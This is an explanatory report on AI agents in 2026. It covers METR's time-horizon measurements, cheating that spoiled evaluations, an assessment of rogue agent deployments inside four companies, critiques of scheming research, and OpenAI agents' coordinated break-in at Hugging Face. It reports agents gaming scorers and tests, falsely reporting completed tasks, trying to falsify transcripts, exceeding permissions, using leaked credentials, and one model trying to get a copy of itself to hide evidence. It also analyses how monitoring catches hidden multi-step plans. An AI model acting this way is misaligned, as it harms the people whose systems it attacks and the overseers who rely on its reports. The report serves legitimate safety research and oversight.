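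These figures don't quite fit together. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes log₂(27), or about 4.75, doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. A doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours, and the old rate of one every seven months would have produced about 7 hours.

One reason is that comparing endpoints uses only two models, while a published doubling time normally comes from a line fitted through many, and the slope of that line depends on the period it covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested several kinds of curve against the record in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.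 If growth has sped up, a line through recent models will be steeper than one through the whole period. Rounding also affects the result, because METR's original estimate for the best model of March 2025 was nearer 50 minutes than an hour, and starting from 50 minutes shortens the calculated doubling time to 4.0 months.

The other reason is that the two figures being compared were measured on different tasks, and a model's horizon depends on the tasks as well as on the model. METR had warned since May 2026 that its earlier suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks to measure the newest models.

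When METR enlarged its original task set in January 2026, it did not run models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so it could not directly compare growth rates on the two sets over the whole period (METR, 2026). It instead combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models, and found the same doubling time as on the original set, 196 days.

Without such a check, the results can be absurd. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different set of machine-learning problems and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure for the same model. Comparing METR's figure for Opus 4.5 with the WeirdML figure for Opus 4.6 would suggest that horizons had grown almost eightfold in two and a half months, or doubled every 25 days. On the WeirdML problems alone, the doubling time is 4.8 months. The two sources give fairly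 similar growth rates even though their estimates in hours are far apart, which is a reason to trust the trend more than any single estimate.

### Scoring without doing the task

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and could not get a usable estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer and used it instead of solving the problem. METR could treat those runs in three ways, and each gave a very different horizon.

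| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours, and a model fails two of its six runs and cheats on the other four. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, so the model has no successes in six runs. Counting cheating as success gives four in six, and dropping the cheating runs gives none in two. If the model had cheated on all six, dropping those runs would leave no data for the task. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks this way, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

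Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since a model that finds a loophole might also have been able to do the task as intended. Counting it as success instead measures the model's skill at finding loopholes the testers had not closed. That skill may be the more interesting result for someone worried about AIs evading monitoring, and reward hacking reached real systems in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

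METR still reached a judgement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models at software and research tasks, or that it could fully automate AI research. This approach seems sensible, but it left the outside tester relying on the company's numbers when its own had failed. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

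METR's usual rule works only if the testers notice the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would catch worse. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. By METR's reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's later clean result on the test OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face attack is welcome, but it could also mean that the model has learned to avoid detection.

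### Do errors compound?

Sceptics about long plans can make their case without a benchmark, because small error rates compound. If each step of a plan works 99% of the time and a single failed step ruins the whole plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 90.4% for 10 steps, 36.6% for 100, and less than 1% for 500, so an agent that rarely fails at any one step could still be useless on a long task.

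One reply is to try again. If the 100-step plan succeeds 36.6% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.366)⁵ ≈ 89.8%

Five copies of a model can make the five attempts at once. For the extra attempts to help, someone must be able to tell which one worked, and the attempts must fail for unrelated reasons. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

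In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each mixed task was one half, five tries at every task would solve about 97% of the mixed ones but add nothing to the other two groups, so the overall success rate would rise from 50% to about 66%. It would rise to 97% if GPT-5 had an independent one-half chance on each try at every task.

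A better reply is that one failed step need not ruin a plan. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and a 100-step plan succeeds 90.5% of the time. METR attributed the growth in horizons up to 2025 mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The error rate can also fall. Suppose an hour of human work corresponds to 20 steps. A model with a one-hour horizon then makes an unrepaired error on about 3.4% of steps, and one with a 27-hour horizon on about 0.13%. The sceptics' formula is correct, but it predicts little about future models unless the error rate stops falling.

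The argument that small risks compound over many steps still applies where a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. It also applies to evasion, where it favours the defender. If each step of a hidden plan has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, a 100-step plan stays hidden 36.6% of the time. Repairing the mistake afterwards doesn't help, because the alarm has already gone off. Repeated attempts don't help either, since five such plans involve 500 steps and the chance that all five go unnoticed is under 1%. So an agent may become good at long engineering projects well before it can keep a long project secret. The calculation assumes that somebody is watching every step, which is often untrue.

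### An operating system for $916.92

In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents running on its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt (Google, 2026). The system could run a version of the video game Doom. The job took 93 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs, and 15,314 calls to the model. It cost $916.92 at list prices.

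If the compounding-error argument applied in its simple form, this would have been practically impossible with 99% success per call and no repairs, because the chance of 15,314 successes in a row has 66 zeros after the decimal point. Even with 99.99% success per call, the chance is only about 22%. Google's team had built in ways to recover from errors. One type of agent divided up the work and never wrote code. Others wrote code, reviewed it, tried to break it, or audited it for signs that it merely appeared to work. When the coordinating agent approached the limit of the text it could handle, it wrote its state to files and started a successor. A scheduled check found stalled agents so the system could replace them.

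Google reported that the code fell short of what experienced developers would write and that the system lacked many features of a modern one. It also reported that the first complete run had finished suspiciously fast. The team discovered that the agents had been consulting leftover records of earlier runs, so it added safeguards against cheating and started over.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim that same week. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, call AI a "normal technology". The group had only Google's write-up to work from, because the company did not release the prompt, code or logs. They called the "single prompt" claim misleading, since Google disclosed halfway through its post that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Nobody outside the company knows how many attempts went into writing it, or whether Google had tuned the arrangement of specialised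 agents to this task. Google did not define what counted as human intervention, or say how many retries the agents needed or whether anyone restarted them by hand.

They also asked whether the agents had written the operating system or reproduced one from their training data. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many are on the internet. Google itself raised the possibility of copying but did not report comparing the agents' code with existing code. Even without direct copying, patterns in the training data might make an operating system easier to write than other software of the same size. The result would then be a poor guide to how agents perform on unfamiliar tasks.

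Rabanser and colleagues still credited Google for publishing the cost, and they concluded that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader commented that this does not follow, because the critique had just explained how little anyone could verify. The reader has a point about this case, since one undocumented run cannot establish a success rate. But Rabanser and colleagues were considering it alongside other evidence. They argued more broadly that academics, non-profits and governments should run such experiments themselves, because projects of this size are too expensive to repeat often enough for a benchmark.

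### What the tasks leave out

Unlike most work, METR's tasks need no knowledge of a company's history and come with an exact definition of success. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that most projects that take people months also require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person. METR therefore could not tell from a three-year horizon whether a model would manage a three-year project alone or only with the feedback an employee gets from a manager. Nathan Witkin complained in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that people share the chart as though it showed AI replacing much of the knowledge workforce.

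Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and these are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At the October rates, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably below three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

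Part of the gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times professionals who are new to the problem, and someone who knows the project well might finish several times faster, so the same task would count as longer for METR than for OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold difference but argues that the real gap is larger. On his reading of company data, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, and his adjustment involves judgement,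 but if the growth rates really differ, the gap will widen and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to what agents can do inside a company.

AI models fall furthest short on work that has no automatic check. METR's November update included some of this work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Also in November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that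 none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which then led Epoch's general index of ability.

This probably reflects how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well when a program can check the answer thousands of times a day, and badly when nobody will know for months whether an idea was good. Many harmful tasks can be checked quickly. For example, an agent that has broken into a computer can generally tell that it has. Persuading a government or running a company for a year gives no such quick feedback, and these tasks are closer to the abilities discussed by Carlsmith and in the literature on strategic superiority.

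### What a horizon is worth to a company about to release a model

Many readers object that 50% is a low standard, and for ordinary work they are right. An employer would not keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but says that a 99% one would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A low success rate is less of an obstacle to causing harm. A criminal who uses an agent to look for a way into company networks can profit even if it fails on most of them. A company that waits until its model can reliably do a job unsupervised before restricting what strangers can do with it may therefore act too late.

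A long horizon gives that company a good reason to run further tests, particularly in cybersecurity, since METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. A short horizon doesn't show that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's official estimate of 11.3 hours was lower than those of some earlier models, but nobody at METR took that as evidence that Sol was weaker. A rule requiring extra safeguards above, say, 40 hours would have applied to Sol under two of METR's three ways of handling cheating, but not under its usual one.

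A time horizon estimate can also arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it doesn't try to measure every one. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5, which had completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack. METR publishes a horizon only when the model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend, so a company that wants the figure before release has to arrange a private test or run its own.

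Even an early and precise time horizon estimate does not measure how a model behaves when it has real passwords, or whether it would conceal what it had done. Both depend on the model's propensities and access, so METR had to use other methods to study them when it examined the agents that AI companies use internally.

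## METR's 2026 assessment of agents inside four AI companies

AI companies use their newest models for their own engineering and research, often for months before selling them, so a test at release comes too late to catch anything that goes wrong in those months. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know what those agents could do without anyone noticing, not whether they were generally intelligent.

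METR studied the danger of rogue deployments, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a program. To try more approaches at once, the agent starts ten copies of itself on the company's computers, and the engineer never finds out. Those copies are a rogue deployment even if they only work on the engineer's program, because the definition depends on what people know and allow, not on what the agents are working on. Since some rogue deployments, like this one, would be easy to stop, METR also judged how robust one could be, meaning how much effort people would need to find it and shut it down.

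A lasting rogue deployment would require agents to plan the many steps of setting it up, coordinate the work among copies, and keep all the copies hidden.

### What the companies showed METR

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write out as they work through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

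METR assessed companies instead of individual models. Testing a model alone can't show how closely the company monitors it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release something.

Participation was voluntary, and METR disclosed the concessions this required. A company could leave at any time before it approved its confidential details, without the public ever learning that it had taken part. Companies could also remove details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Because its work depends on good relations with the companies, METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. These concessions make the findings more likely to be too mild than too harsh.

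### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents are able to take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a company would prevent it by reliably removing any one of them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. For example, one benchmark asks agents to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, and they could complete versions that would take people weeks. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent.

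The video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that covers AI risk, gives examples of these weaknesses. In one experiment, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. A METR researcher also wrote 32 strategies for getting past a company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

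METR connects this pattern with "hill-climbing", which means making many small attempts and keeping whatever works. An agent can speed up a program this way because it can time each version. But an agent trying to stay hidden gets little feedback until somebody catches it, which is too late to help.

As for opportunity, agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an account of the findings by the advocacy group Secure AI Now. METR found gaps in the companies' monitoring. But monitors also caught many cases of harmful behaviour, and the most advanced models could not work through hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which monitors can read.

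Even weak monitoring is a serious obstacle to a long operation, because a small chance of an alarm at each step adds up over many steps. This helps explain why starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping one going.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR was judging what could have happened, and even the most severe incidents it collected only approached what a minimal rogue deployment would have required.

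### Cheating on hard tasks

Most of the evidence about motive comes from agents that cheated. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and METR describes its figure as a minimum in its summary. A model that appeared to succeed in half its runs on such tasks would therefore have succeeded without cheating in at most 42% of all its runs.

Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, according to METR findings quoted by 80,000 Hours. Companies usually report much lower rates because cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

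METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 where companies applied it.

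### What the cheating implies about intent

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. An agent that cheats this way may behave for a while just like one that is hiding a plan of its own. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took an egregious action to gain long-term power, and no company reported clear signs of long-term hidden goals. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies failed to report or catch.

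Training offers a simpler explanation for the cheating. Developers reward a model when it seems to have solved a problem, so any cheating they miss during training strengthens the habit. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account that had no credit left. Opus wrote in its reasoning that the scoring program checked only the final output, then found a free model online and used that instead.

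80,000 Hours draws on this case to explain why an agent might start a rogue deployment. More computing power makes almost any task easier to finish, so an agent trained hard to finish tasks may take more than it was given. This tendency is a motive in METR's sense, since it makes an attempt more likely. But 80,000 Hours goes too far when it describes such agents as pursuing "their own independent goals", because the extra resources in this case served the user's task.

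An agent that took computers to finish a job has little reason to keep them afterwards, while one with a lasting goal might resist losing them. Secure AI Now accepts that METR did not find coherent long-term goals, but argues that the gap between cheating on a task and subverting oversight to stay autonomous is "a gap in capability". It is also a gap in propensity, because a model could become much better at avoiding detection without acquiring any reason to do so once its task is over.

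*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an online post, also separates cheating from long-term goals. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The writer argues that reward hacking would have to encourage the particular kinds of behaviour that favour schemers, and that current reward hacking mostly does not. The writer still puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from a 2022 estimate of about 25%.

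### The chimpanzees that seemed to talk

In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers thought they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped another chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for his wild relatives. Terrace recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and he suspected that Nim was signing almost at random until he got food or a tickle.

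Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming is repeating these mistakes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and they say they take the risk seriously. They criticize the research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in human terms that the results don't justify.

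One example from Summerfield and colleagues is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and falsely claimed to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse. Nobody outside has seen the full exchange, so it's unclear how much the researcher prompted the lie.

They make a similar point about studies in which researchers tell a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then report that it can hide its abilities. That result could simply mean that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing some maths problems and shutting itself down. A model that sometimes chooses the maths seems to be resisting shutdown. Nobody would be alarmed if the same model wavered between an instruction to recommend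 one dessert and information that another was better.

They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to betray anyone offstage. Instead, they want counts of how often a behaviour occurs, control conditions, and separate tests of capability and propensity. They say a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is still a risk, but a much smaller one, because people can tell it what to do.

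### Which of METR's findings survive

The catalogue of 44 incidents is the part most open to this criticism. METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions from its own tests that it had judged to be cheating, and chose the 18 most interesting. Another 21 incidents came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from OpenAI's, a difference that probably reflects how much detail each company publishes. The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but it can't show how often, or which company's agents behave worst. METR also used an AI model, Opus 4.7, to grade severity within each tier, which adds another layer of interpretation.

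The cheating rates are stronger evidence because they are counts over many runs. They come from a handful of very hard tasks, so they don't apply to ordinary use. But METR did not build those tasks around a story that invited cheating, and its catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also gave little weight to artificial demonstrations when judging motive. These choices avoid much of what Summerfield and colleagues object to in the shutdown studies.

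The explanation that models are only following instructions also doesn't fit several cases. Opus 4.6 was told to use one model but used another. Once the account was empty, it could not have completed the task as specified, but it could have reported the problem. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an Anthropic agent that exploited loopholes despite instructions not to cheat. If agents break explicit instructions when a task is hard, people's ability to instruct them is less reassuring.

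Human-like language is a harder problem, since "motive", "deception" and "rogue" are words for describing people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) argues that "rogue" suits headlines and obscures important issues. METR's definition of a rogue deployment withstands this objection because it depends on what people know and allow. An investigator could establish that twenty unauthorised agents were running without judging what the agents wanted.

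Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers should call a system deceptive only after showing that it misleads others while keeping an accurate representation of the truth. One of METR's cases meets that standard fairly well. An agent that had obtained the answer key submitted a deliberately worse answer, reasoning that a perfect one might reveal the cheating. Summerfield and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect how it reached its output. This is less of a concern for hard tasks, because METR found that the models could not do them without writing out their reasoning.

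METR's evidence still lacks a controlled comparison, in which the same agent does the same task under conditions that differ in one respect. *SchemeArena* (2026) is closer to that design because it varies the features of a scenario separately and measures propensity apart from capability. But it tested older models, such as OpenAI's o1, and used another AI model to simulate the tools, so the agents never acted on a real system.

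*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports on the everyday use of AI, based on more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. It identifies 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing interest alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase, though growing use of agents might. People are also more likely to post a conversation in which something went wrong. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but they included agents disregarding direct instructions, circumventing safeguards and lying to users, much as in METR's tests.

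METR's conclusion about small rogue deployments mostly holds, because it requires only an agent that can start copies of itself, sometimes exceeds its permissions to finish a task, and works where people might not notice. The agent does not need a hidden long-term goal. METR did not claim that agents in early 2026 were secretly working towards such goals, and that claim would not hold.

### The forecast and what followed

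METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because AI capabilities were advancing quickly. In a passage that Futurism quotes, METR said this forecast applied only if companies did not improve their alignment, security and monitoring.

Some of the evidence since then is indirect. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that abilities important to AI research were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure. But the agents METR studied in the spring were already good at long tasks with checkable results. Their weaknesses were judgement and stealth, which time horizons mostly don't measure. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

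Outside scrutiny of that change was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review, but these terms gave METR less access and independence than it had in the spring. METR expects different terms in future and tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026.

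The most direct evidence came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who led the spring assessment with Hjalmar Wijk and later helped investigate the attack. She wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one researcher's impression, and her own team's forecast was at stake. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar behaviour, and find out whether copies had colluded.

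## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

About two months after METR published its forecast about rogue deployments, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages without permission, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test, so they only partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. Staff knew the agents were running but not what they were doing.

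The agents showed all three abilities in the same attack. They carried out a long plan, divided the work among themselves and tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

### Two investigations

Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's 37-page technical report traces events from April, when an agent first left a file on a shared company server, to the clean-up in late July. It covers the security flaws, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response.

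The other report, the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. It examines what the agents did, what they wrote in their reasoning and how they worked together. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, the week of the attack. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' training, OpenAI's safeguards, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the quality of the company's own investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of most of what happened in May and June.

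### A test with tasks nobody could do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task identifies a weakness in a piece of software for the agent to exploit. An agent that succeeds can read a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which it submits as proof.

Some of the weaknesses turned out to be useless to an attacker. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, but it can be hard to tell whether someone could exploit a given flaw, and they estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. For every 100 tasks discussed, then, 93 belonged to the 198 unsolved ones and 7 to the other 700:

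(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in these discussions. OpenAI had also let some agents reason far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up in the discussions.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access but could reach a server that supplied software packages, because many tasks require extra software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

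### From a note in May to an outage in July

Agents began leaving each other notes during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a message on the package server asking others to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and started adding their own. By 26 May agents had found a way through the server to the internet, partly by using information from these notes. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

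In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff who responded traced it to the test. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken control of it, so they shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Rebuilding the server also wiped the messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The responders on 27 June, however, had known about it. Testing resumed on 7 July.

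### Looking for a way to fool the scorer

On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. At about 11 p.m. UTC, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, and that post became the main message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could produce the right answer without breaking into anything.

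The agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and a cheating agent would have passed by submitting the right one. However, some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the transcript, the record of an agent's actions, to see whether the agent had used the intended weakness. The agents called any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected its transcript to reveal the cheating.

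Because of this mistake, some agents tried to replace the target programs with versions they could break into in the intended way, while others worked on falsifying transcripts or interfering with the scoring. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so no agent could learn from its own result that the scorer was simpler than it had assumed.

Hugging Face became part of the plan on 9 July, when the agent that had started the board noticed that the site hosted records of another company's model taking a similar test. The records required approval to access, so the agent asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Agents then tried to open accounts, requested access to private datasets and looked for ways around the site's defences against bots.

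Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
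| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, but their result differs from the first accounts. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face concluded in its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that tricking the scorer usually mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

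All these accounts describe reward hacking, but studying a scorer to deceive it later implies more planning than stealing an answer does. Many agents, however, had no clear idea how the break-in would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped that old logs might contain something new, and wrote that it could "help broader ecosystem".

The agents were much better at carrying out individual steps than at judging whether the plan made sense, which fits the pattern METR found in the spring. An agent could tell quickly whether it had broken into a server, but it had no such feedback on whether the break-in would help fool a scorer it had never seen. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer they imagined, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they gained nothing on their actual scores.

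### The break-in and its discovery

Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract private information from a Hugging Face server. After another agent posted instructions for repeating this, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. By about 4 p.m. UTC they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took them less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to having administrator rights across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some internal data and many credentials.

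At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main attack coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of computing time together. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data.

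The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research servers, and their activity set off a security alarm. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

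OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were responsible. The July events are still consistent with METR's judgement that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Hugging Face expelled the agents within about two days of the break-in, and OpenAI identified its role a day after the 19 July alarm. But METR's judgement applies only once an investigation is under way, and after the 27 June alarm staff had looked at the agents' behaviour and let it continue.

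### How 1,200 agents divided the work

More than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared information or ideas in roughly 37,000 messages and asked questions or made requests in another 19,000. Some agents with the same task formed teams.

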